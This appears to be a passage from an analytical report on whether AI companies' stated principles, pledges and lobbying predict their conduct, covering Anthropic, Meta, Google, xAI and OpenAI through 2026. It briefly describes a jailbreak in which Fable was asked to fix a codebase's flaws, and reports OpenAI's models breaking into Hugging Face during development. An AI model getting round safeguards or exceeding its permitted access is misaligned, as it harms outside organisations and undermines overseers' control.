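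There is less evidence that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone. According to mythos.one, an unofficial website, leaked material described a model that needed substantially more computing power than Claude Opus. High prices and few users would be consistent with a shortage. But in June Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people within days of its launch, so any shortage had eased by then or had never been severe. A shortage could have influenced the timing, but it can't explain why Anthropic put special blocks on hacking.

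Most likely, safety concerns determined how Anthropic released the model, and commercial interest helped keep the delay short. The episode is therefore moderately informative about the company. Anthropic was willing to restrict a valuable product without being forced to, for about as long as it took to build adequate safeguards, though it alone decided when they were adequate.

#### The government's order

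Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about the Fable and Mythos models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models or giving any foreign person access to them. The law firm called the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. Because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, the company disabled both models for everyone.

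Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak that essentially involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before launch, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

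If this account is right, the order was a poor response to a narrow problem, but the account comes mostly from one side. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published the order. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* records that the department ended it on 30 June, after 18 days. The suspension and its end therefore don't establish whether Anthropic released Fable too early or whether the safeguards were sound.

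Anthropic complied, but objected that a government power to block unsafe models should rest on a transparent process set out in statute. This was consistent with its earlier position, which is also convenient, since a company can support such a power in principle and find fault with each use of it. Anthropic's safeguards and public statements didn't help much in predicting whether customers would have Fable in late June, because the decision had passed to the government.

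### Meta and open weights

Meta's statements about openness were more emphatic than anything Anthropic had said in public about the frontier. In a 2024 blog post, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" because it would spread the benefits of AI and keep power out of a few companies' hands. (Meta and many others call open-weight models "open source", although critics say the Llama licences were too restrictive for the term.)

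Zuckerberg qualified his support for open models almost from the start. On a podcast in 2024, he said it might not be safe to open a model if its abilities changed significantly (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). In July 2025, he wrote in a public letter on "superintelligence" that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source".

About eight months later, Meta acted on it. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without releasing the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported Zuckerberg's assurance that the Muse family would include new open models, and Meta has since delivered some:

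| Date in 2026 | What Meta said or did |
|---|---|
| 8 April | Launched Muse Spark with closed weights and said open models would follow |
| 10 August | Announced open weights for the smaller Muse Glimmer, and promised a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks" |
| 2 September | Released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open the weights |
| 12 October | Launched Muse Wonder, its most capable model, with closed weights |
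| 15 October | Released the weights of Muse Spark Open |

The August promise came with a 6,500-word manifesto, in which Zuckerberg argued that the greatest danger from AI was concentrated control and that one remedy was to "put the technology in everybody's hands", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta took 66 days to release the larger model, which is long for "coming weeks" but probably doesn't break the promise. During that time it launched Muse Spark 1.3 and declined to commit itself, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). That refusal was more useful to a forecaster than the manifesto, because it showed that Meta was now deciding model by model.

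By October, Meta was keeping its most powerful model closed and had made the policy explicit. Alexandr Wang, its AI chief, said that for security and performance reasons the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, though it wants to keep offering good open alternatives. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, contrasts this with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

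Meta still releases open models, but it is no longer expected to open its best one. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". Anyone can download its 816 billion parameters, but its licence limits commercial use, whereas Muse Glimmer was released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

Meta cites safety and performance as its reasons for this change, but money explains it at least as well. In 2024 Zuckerberg said that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would for closed providers, because Meta's business was not selling access to models. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) now offers the new model to developers through the company's own paid interface. Anyone who had noted Zuckerberg's reason and then saw Meta start charging for access could have predicted that its best models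 would stay closed, whereas someone relying only on the principle of openness would have predicted the opposite.

### Safety reports that came late

Companies and their critics disagree about when an obligation to publish a safety report begins, which complicates scoring even these seemingly simpler promises. Under the 2023 White House commitments, Google agreed to publish a report on each significant new model it released publicly. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published the model card 22 days later, on 16 April. A fuller technical report followed in June.

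Google said the March version was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the company had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when it became generally available. The fairer figure for the delay is 22 days, counted from the March release, because members of the public were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro that month, developers could pay for it from early April, and the commitment referred to public releases without an exception for experiments. Google's card was early only if measured from general availability, which came on 17 June. That April, OpenAI said it would not publish a system card for GPT-4.1 because it was not a frontier model.

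xAI had accepted an actual deadline, since the Seoul pledge called for a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. That day xAI published a document marked as a draft, which applied only to future models that it was not yet developing. xAI said it would issue a revised version within three months. It finally did so on 20 August, 102 days after that second deadline, and does not appear to have explained the delay publicly.

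In the meantime, on 9 July, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results. xAI published the card on the same day as the framework, 42 days after releasing the model. It had not signed the White House commitments, so the delay was more a departure from normal industry practice than a breach of a specific promise.

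| Document | Due, or model released | Published | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's revised safety framework | 10 May 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 102 |
| Grok 4 model card | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro model card | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview system card | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 0 |
| Muse Spark Open model card | 15 October 2026 | 15 October 2026 | 0 |

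Google and xAI, which had both been late with earlier safety reports, improved in November 2025. Google published a model card when it launched Gemini 3 Pro, and xAI did the same with Grok 4.1. Criticism may have helped, since journalists and campaigners had drawn attention to each missing document.

Publishing on time, however, is weak evidence of good safety work. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute had found no procedure at xAI linking a breached capability threshold to a deployment decision, and no test results on whether its models could do AI research. A company can also publish one document promptly and postpone a more useful one. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) came with a model card, but said only that a full evaluation report would be "available soon". Releasing the weights before the full report matters because Meta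 can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Internal use raises a similar problem, because promises tied to public release don't cover the period before it, when a company may already be using a model with dangerous abilities. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview was on time by the usual measure, and it covered a model that the public could not buy. But Anthropic's staff had been using early versions of the model for 42 days when the card was published.

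### Principles, dates and conditions

The dated promise was the easiest of these statements to use, although xAI missed its date. A forecaster who in February 2025 gave an 80% chance that xAI would publish its revised framework within three months would have had a squared error of 0.64, which is bad. The same 80% on publication by the end of the year would have had an error of only 0.04. Although the date was a poor guide to when xAI would publish, it was a good reason to expect publication, partly because outsiders knew when the document was late and could complain.

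Companies' stated principles were the worst predictors of their behaviour where prediction mattered most. Anthropic's reluctance to speed up the field and Meta's belief in openness matched what the companies were doing when they announced them, but no longer did once the companies had leading models to sell. A forecaster should treat such a principle as evidence of the company's current incentives, and ask what changes would make it inconvenient.

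A condition can be a useful predictor if outsiders can see when it has been met. Anthropic's condition for releasing a Mythos-class model correctly indicated that the public version would have extra safeguards, but it didn't help outsiders predict the release date, because only Anthropic judged whether the safeguards were ready. Zuckerberg didn't intend his remark about revenue as a condition, but it worked as one because anyone could see when Meta began to charge for its models.

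## Safety teams and the computing power promised to them

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways for people to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power of the chips that train and run AI models. OpenAI closed the team ten months later, and people familiar with its work said it had never received anything close to 20%. Although OpenAI gave a figure, its wording was loose enough for the company to argue that it hasn't broken the promise.

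### What the wording allowed

The words "to date" limited the promise to a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. As the company bought more chips, the promised amount would stay the same but become a smaller share of the total. The South China Morning Post left out those two words and described the promise as a fifth of the computing power "secured over the next four years", which would have been a much larger commitment.

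OpenAI didn't say how it would spread the computing power over the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team, who said the researchers never learned whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the computing power in the fourth.

The difference is large. Suppose OpenAI's chips could do 100 units of work a year in July 2023, and its capacity then doubled every year. Over four years the company would have 1,500 units. Giving the effort 20 units a year would use 5.3% of that total, while giving it five a year would use 1.3%.

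OpenAI also promised the computing power to the alignment problem rather than to the team. It called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so it could count computing power used for alignment research elsewhere in the company. On that reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep the promise. It does not appear to have published what it has counted so far.

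### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that its computing power came from OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget and fell far short of the promised share. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets, but executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests. The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

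The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman and the staff forced Altman's return. A sixth said the team had struggled to get computing power from the start. The team may have suffered partly because it had lost its most influential defender, but if the sixth source is right, OpenAI was already neglecting its promise while Sutskever, one of its founders, was there to argue for it.

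A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. That share is well below 20% a year, or even 5%. It would fit the schedule that left most of the computing power to the fourth year, but the team no longer existed by then.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and former employees had a reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back their equity if they criticised the company. (Altman said OpenAI had never enforced that clause and was changing the paperwork.) The evidence that OpenAI gave the team too little computing power is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that it broke the literal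 promise is weaker.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's resignation by describing a different approach to safety, with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. OpenAI's priorities after May 2024 don't explain why executives had refused the team's requests while the pledge stood.

OpenAI benefited from the pledge immediately because the announcement also served as a job advertisement. The company would have to provide the computing power later, and without a schedule or public reporting, outsiders could not tell when it fell behind.

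### Closures, mergers and departures

OpenAI has since reorganised its safety work several times. Most of the dates below come from The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

| Date | Change | People and work affected |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Closed Superalignment | Sutskever and Leike resigned; about 25 staff moved to other teams |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness team ended | Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
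| February 2026 | Closed Mission Alignment | Seven staff moved; its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" |
| July 2026 | Put safety teams under the vice-president of research | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, left |
| Late July 2026 | Split up the Preparedness team, according to the *Financial Times*; OpenAI denies disbanding it | Senior staff in existing teams took over each area of risk |

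Not all of these were clearly cuts to safety. The Next Web calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says the team's purpose was to promote the company's mission of making AI benefit everyone. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, points out that OpenAI itself had described the work as keeping its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". A count of safety staff could reasonably include all seven of the team's members or none of them.

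The July merger could plausibly give safety staff either more or less influence over models and launches. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in these decisions. In the same memo, which WIRED obtained, he said OpenAI was training models much faster and had shortened its release cycles. Critics reply that safety staff who report to the head of research have less power to delay what the researchers build. Cases where safety staff wanted a delay and research leaders didn't would show which effect is stronger, but companies rarely publish them.

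The dispute over the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, is partly about what counts as a team. OpenAI told Constantin that it has separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The *Financial Times* had described much the same arrangement. Nobody appears to have lost a job, but Constantin argues that no single team now sees all the risks together. OpenAI's answer is only partly reassuring, because reporting to the same executive doesn't mean that the specialists assess a model jointly.

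By August 2026, Axios had listed four recent departures from safety and ethics roles at OpenAI: Heidecke; Achiam; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year. But Fortune (2026) reported at least six senior departures from other parts of the company between April and August, including the heads of the Sora video app, enterprise sales and the applications business. Safety staff are a small part of OpenAI, so four departures may still be a high rate, but we can't compare the rates without knowing how many people each group employed.

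### Monitoring costs are a different 20%

In August 2026, when it disclosed its two-week training pause, OpenAI published another figure of 20%. It said its new monitoring system uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the "inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its parameters in training. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and tests in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools, as well as all other use of Astra with tools.

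The new 20% figure is a share of the computing power used for monitored work, not of OpenAI's total. If the company had 1,000 units of computing power and used 100 to run monitored models, monitoring would add 20 units, or 2% of the total. If it used 500 for monitored models, monitoring would add 100, or 10%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not say how much of its computing power it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate monitoring's share of the total. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* nevertheless described dedicating "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" to monitoring.

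The two amounts are also for different work. OpenAI promised the 2023 computing power for research into how to control future AI systems, which nobody yet knew how to do. It uses monitoring to watch its current models and to help protect itself from another breach like the one at Hugging Face. Counting monitoring as alignment research would make the 2023 pledge look better than it should.

Still, the monitoring cost may predict what OpenAI will do better than its promise of computing power to the Superalignment team. That team had to request its computing power each quarter, and executives could refuse, whereas monitoring costs rise automatically as OpenAI does more of the risky work, unless it weakens the monitoring or exempts some of that work. OpenAI calls the figure a current estimate and says the cost varies substantially between workloads.

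Forecasters will be able to check the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's spending promise sooner. In March 2026 it committed to invest at least $1 billion within 12 months, with "AI resilience" as a core focus. The money comes from a larger fund that also covers health research, and OpenAI gave no separate figure for AI in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey. Like the 20% pledge, this promise could be kept without the public knowing how much went to safety.

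### Safety staff at other companies

Outsiders know less about safety staffing at the other large developers, none of which appears to publish a regular headcount. The Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's technical safety research but found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI. It could not identify any internal body at Google DeepMind that could stop a release independently of executives.

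The institute's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways, so silence from former Meta staff is less reassuring than it would be elsewhere. OpenAI's safety departures are unusually well documented partly because so many of the people involved have spoken publicly. Simply counting critical former employees would therefore penalise the company whose former staff feel freest to talk.

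Hiring gets much less coverage than departures, and new teams can include existing staff. Leike said in 2023 that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined Superalignment, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). Counting the new team as extra staff would have overstated the growth in 2023 and then the loss in 2024, when about 25 people stayed at the company under different managers.

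### What companies publish

Published research offers another way to compare companies. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. With help from an OpenAI model, they classed 1,178 of them as about safety and reliability.

The total of 9,439 papers may count the safety papers twice. It is the sum of 1,178 safety papers and the 8,261 papers that the study's table lists under "all generative AI". If "all" includes the safety papers, their share is 14.3%; if it doesn't, their share is 12.5%. After dividing credit for each paper among its co-authors' institutions, Strauss and colleagues put safety's share at 16% for the companies and 12% for the universities.

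Output varied enormously between companies. These adjusted figures cover all their generative AI research, not only safety:

| Company | Papers | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |

Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any of the universities, including work on privacy and security. Anthropic and OpenAI published far fewer but were cited the most, especially for their research on alignment. The five companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and left ethics and bias mainly to academics. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-risk uses and harms such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion. They produced about six papers on behavioural problems such as persuasion and flattery, and none on addiction or on users forming relationships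 with chatbots.

This emphasis matches how the companies talk. OpenAI's website posts used "safe" and "risk" far more often than "ethics". Its research also gave a hint about its rules. Leading companies had published almost nothing on persuasion in the period just before OpenAI dropped it from its safety framework in April 2025, though one such match could easily be a coincidence.

The counts are less useful for ranking the companies. Strauss and colleagues gathered papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but not from Meta's, so they probably undercount Meta's papers. Their data also omit one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, which would have raised the company's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters. They exclude system cards too, where OpenAI now reports tests of how its models handle mental health and self-harm, so they miss some work on deployed products.

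A paper also doesn't show that its authors had any say over a release. Superalignment's best-known paper came out while executives were refusing the team's requests for computing power. Publishing less doesn't necessarily mean doing less safety work. Google DeepMind published much less in 2024 than in 2023, but Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons.

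### Do departures give warning?

If safety staff leave because they can see that a company is about to loosen its rules, their exits should help forecasters predict the change. OpenAI has the best record for testing this, though it is short and includes only one rewrite of the company's safety framework, in April 2025. Only one of the four reorganisations between May 2024 and July 2026 that OpenAI doesn't dispute, the end of AGI Readiness, came within six months before that rewrite. A six-month period chosen at random from the framework's first three years would include the rewrite about one time in five, so the reorganisations gave almost no extra warning.

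A longer window would also include the end of Superalignment, 11 months before the rewrite. But a warning that leaves almost a year for something to happen isn't much use, and it would be easy to keep stretching the window until it fitted the events.

Staff departures don't always signal coming recklessness. Heidecke left OpenAI in July 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported Bakalar's exit in mid-August, but over the same weeks OpenAI paused training and tightened its controls. A forecast of recklessness with Astra based on those exits would have been wrong.

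A resignation can also reflect events at another company. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face contributed to an Anthropic researcher's decision to quit in September. That resignation was poor evidence of what Anthropic would do next.

Departures have been more informative about particular promises than about policy in general. Kahn's sources said that only Sutskever had enough influence to win computing power for Superalignment, and he never returned to work after November 2023. A forecaster who knew that could have lowered their estimate of the chance that OpenAI would keep its 20% pledge six months before the team closed. Leike's complaint about computing power was also specific enough to be useful, but it came when the team was already finished.

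OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees around the start of October 2026 may provide another test. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was examining it from outside. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak says the company told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, while Wang says the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI says all three repeatedly broke its rules on sensitive information but hasn't published details.

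The three fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify giving METR less access. Altman had promised on 12 September to expand access for outside evaluators, and OpenAI told NPR after the firings that it stood by that commitment. The dismissals will have been a real warning if METR gets less access to OpenAI's next investigation than it had to this one, and another false alarm if it gets at least as much.

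## Calls for regulation and lobbying on actual bills

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". The request was unusual for a chief executive, since such an agency could shut down OpenAI's main product, but it carried little risk because no such bill was close to passing. A company's position on an actual bill is usually more informative, because the bill has specific terms that the company would have to follow if it passed.

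### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties, including traceability and human oversight, on systems it classes as "high risk". *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission about OpenAI's attempts to keep its systems out of that class. Three OpenAI staff, worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default, met Commission officials in June 2022. In September the company sent a seven-page white paper in which it argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system".

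OpenAI asked EU lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions, and permission to make safety updates without a lengthy official assessment. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave providers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties. OpenAI told TIME that it supported the separate category for foundation models and had commented on the draft at policymakers' request. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so it is hard to tell how much of the outcome was due to OpenAI.

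TIME contrasted this lobbying with Altman's public calls for regulation, but OpenAI sent the white paper eight months before the Senate testimony. The company could have changed its position in between, though Altman's remarks later in May 2023 suggest that it had not changed much. He told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then said it had no plans to leave.

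The testimony and the white paper also differed on whether regulation should depend on how a model is used. Altman's licence would apply to a powerful model whatever its use, whereas under the white paper's proposal the strictest duties would depend on use. From June 2023, when TIME published the white paper, forecasters could ask which of the two better predicted OpenAI's position on the next bill.

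### Positions on five measures

Most of the later fights took place in American states:

- California's SB 1047 covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers would have had to set up safety governance before training began. The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it in September 2024.
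- California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
- New York's RAISE Act, also from 2025, has similar requirements but a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.
- Illinois's SB 315, from 2026, adds independent safety audits.
- Federal proposals in 2025 would have overridden state AI laws such as these.

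The table gives each company's position on them. "Sought changes" means that the company asked for different terms without formally opposing the bill.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Opposed, Aug 2024 | Sought changes, July 2024; qualified support, Aug 2024 | Opposed, 2024 | Opposed, 2024 | Elon Musk gave qualified support, Aug 2024 |
| Federal limits on state laws | In favour, 2025 | Against, 2025 | In favour, 2025 | In favour, 2025 | – |
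| SB 53 | Sought changes, Aug 2025; said in Sept 2026 that it had supported the law | Supported, Sept 2025 | – | – | – |
| RAISE Act | Said in Sept 2026 that it had supported the law | Welcomed it after signing, Dec 2025 | Trade groups opposed, 2025 | Trade groups opposed, 2025 | – |
| SB 315 | Said in Sept 2026 that it had supported the law | – | – | – | – |

The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic come mostly from their own letters and posts. Those for Google, Meta and xAI come from a record of lobbying that the Future of Life Institute compiled up to mid-2025. A dash means that these sources show no position, though the company may still have taken one. For instance, groups such as Tech:NYC, which Meta co-founded, opposed the RAISE Act on behalf of Google and Meta, so neither company needed to sign anything itself.

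A company's position on SB 1047 was a poor predictor of how safely it operated. The two companies on the bill's side, Anthropic and xAI, came first and seventh in the institute's 2026 index, while OpenAI and Google, which opposed it, came second and third. Musk's support was consistent with his statement that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, but supporting a bill that might never become law didn't require xAI to build a safety team.

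### Opposing a bill while wanting regulation

A company can sincerely want regulation and still oppose a particular bill. SB 1047 had flaws that people with no stake in an AI company also saw. After the last major amendments, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote that "there are still substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". A bad first law could also discredit regulation in general.

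OpenAI (2024) also made a reasonable argument for federal rules in its letter opposing SB 1047. It pointed out that expertise on biological and nuclear weapons sits mostly in federal agencies, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. It also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Altman's testimony had asked Congress to create an agency, so on this view OpenAI did not contradict it by opposing a state bill.

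This defence is weaker given what the companies asked for. If OpenAI had objected mainly to flaws in the text, it could have proposed better text, but it suggested no amendments in its letter. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision". That is a little unfair, because OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing the bill, though not to what the bill would require of developers. Wiener also argued that SB 1047 would have large companies carry out tests they had already committed to, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

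OpenAI's preference for federal rules would have been more convincing if the company had named a federal bill that would bind it. The letter mentioned three bills that OpenAI had endorsed, which it described as backing the new US AI Safety Institute, widening access to research resources and funding AI education. None of those aims requires a developer to do anything.

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on the same day as OpenAI's letter. It agreed that the federal government might be the best place to handle such risks, but it feared Congress would not act in time and said the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". So a preference for federal rules doesn't by itself explain OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047. OpenAI must also have thought the bill was worse than having no law while Congress deliberated. In 2025 OpenAI went further and supported overriding state laws before Congress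 had passed any replacement.

### Anthropic's amendments and its critics

Anthropic had asked for major changes to SB 1047 before it gave that qualified support. In a letter of 23 July 2024, it said it did not support the bill as written but would if lawmakers made all of those changes (Anthropic, 2024). Under its proposal, companies would still have had to publish safety plans, but the state could not have prescribed their contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could have acted only against companies that had no plan, violated their plan, lied about it, or posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, courts would have considered the quality of the company's plan in deciding liability.

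Anthropic's other requests were more technical: scrapping a proposed state agency for frontier models, narrowing the protection for whistleblowers, and extending the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. Lawmakers accepted many of the changes, and Anthropic judged the result to be about halfway between the original bill and its own version.

ControlAI accuses Anthropic of hypocrisy for warning that AI could cause large-scale destruction within one to three years while lobbying against enforcement. It says the company wanted fines "only" after a catastrophe. It also says Anthropic called for governments to create testing and auditing regimes, then lobbied against those requirements in California's bill.

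Anthropic argued in its letters that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own Responsible Scaling Policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It said detailed rules might therefore lock the industry into poor practices, whereas the threat of liability would push companies to find good ones. It also said prescriptive rules could make more sense in "as little as 2-3 years".

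ControlAI overstates the charge about fines, because Anthropic's proposal allowed some enforcement before any harm occurred. But ControlAI's broader criticism has some merit. Liability is a weak deterrent against a disaster so large that the company responsible could never pay for the damage. And if Anthropic thought a catastrophe was possible within one to three years, waiting two or three years for detailed rules would have taken up most of the dangerous period.

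SB 53 makes Anthropic's reply harder to accept. The law closely resembles the lighter half of the company's 2024 proposal, with published plans, penalties for dishonesty and 15 days to report most incidents. It omits the liability rule that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal and had offered in exchange for weaker enforcement. Anthropic still endorsed SB 53, three weeks before Newsom signed it. That may have been sensible after the veto of SB 1047, but Anthropic accepted light enforcement without the liability rule.

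### How OpenAI came to ask for a stricter law

In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom proposing that the state treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a US agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He argued that this would avoid duplication, and that federal bodies can run tests involving secret information, which a state can't do.

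Both points are fair, but OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the EU code, and it already had a relationship with the US agency, so it was asking California to accept steps it had largely taken. The proposal would also have let a company meet the state's requirements by signing a voluntary agreement, without California checking what it did afterwards.

A year later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the same law, weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). One change would have required companies to promptly notify any organisation whose security their models had bypassed during development or testing. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in the last days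 of their session. The article also quotes Miles Brundage, who formerly ran policy research at OpenAI: "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails."

On 9 September, Lehane wrote in *The AI policy window is open* (2026) that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. He did not mention the alternative OpenAI had sought in 2025. He also endorsed four more California bills, on independent safety assessments, AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots and screening of gene-synthesis orders. He admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them and attributed the change to a recent jump in what models could do.

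That explanation is plausible, since OpenAI had just found that Astra was its first model with Critical hacking ability. But all four bills had already passed the legislature, so endorsing them was less informative than fighting for them in committee would have been. Stricter rules also cost OpenAI less than before, because it had already announced expensive monitoring of its own. Laws requiring every company to do more safety work would reduce the advantage of rivals that spent less.

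### Company money and executives' money

Election spending also shows what companies and their leaders want from lawmakers. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that those focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 cycle. Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its rival Public First wants stronger safeguards.

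Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations to super PACs and other political groups from AI companies, executives and investors. That total measures the industry's effort to gain influence, but it combines money from opposing sides and doesn't separate companies from individuals.

| Who paid | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nothing, by its own account | – |
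| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| OpenAI employees | Over $200,000 planned | Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC |
| Anthropic | At least $20 million | A nonprofit linked to Public First |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | $1 million | Public First |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors | $25 million each | Leading the Future |

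OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had made no donations to super PACs or candidates, did not direct Leading the Future and was not represented by it. Lehane told CNN that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*). There is no evidence that company money reached Leading the Future.

Even so, people had reason to connect OpenAI with Leading the Future. The group spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores in a New York congressional primary. Bores co-authored the RAISE Act, which OpenAI says it supported. Brockman said in May that he did not agree with all of the group's spending, and Inc. (2026) reports that OpenAI employees questioned Lehane about the relationship that month.

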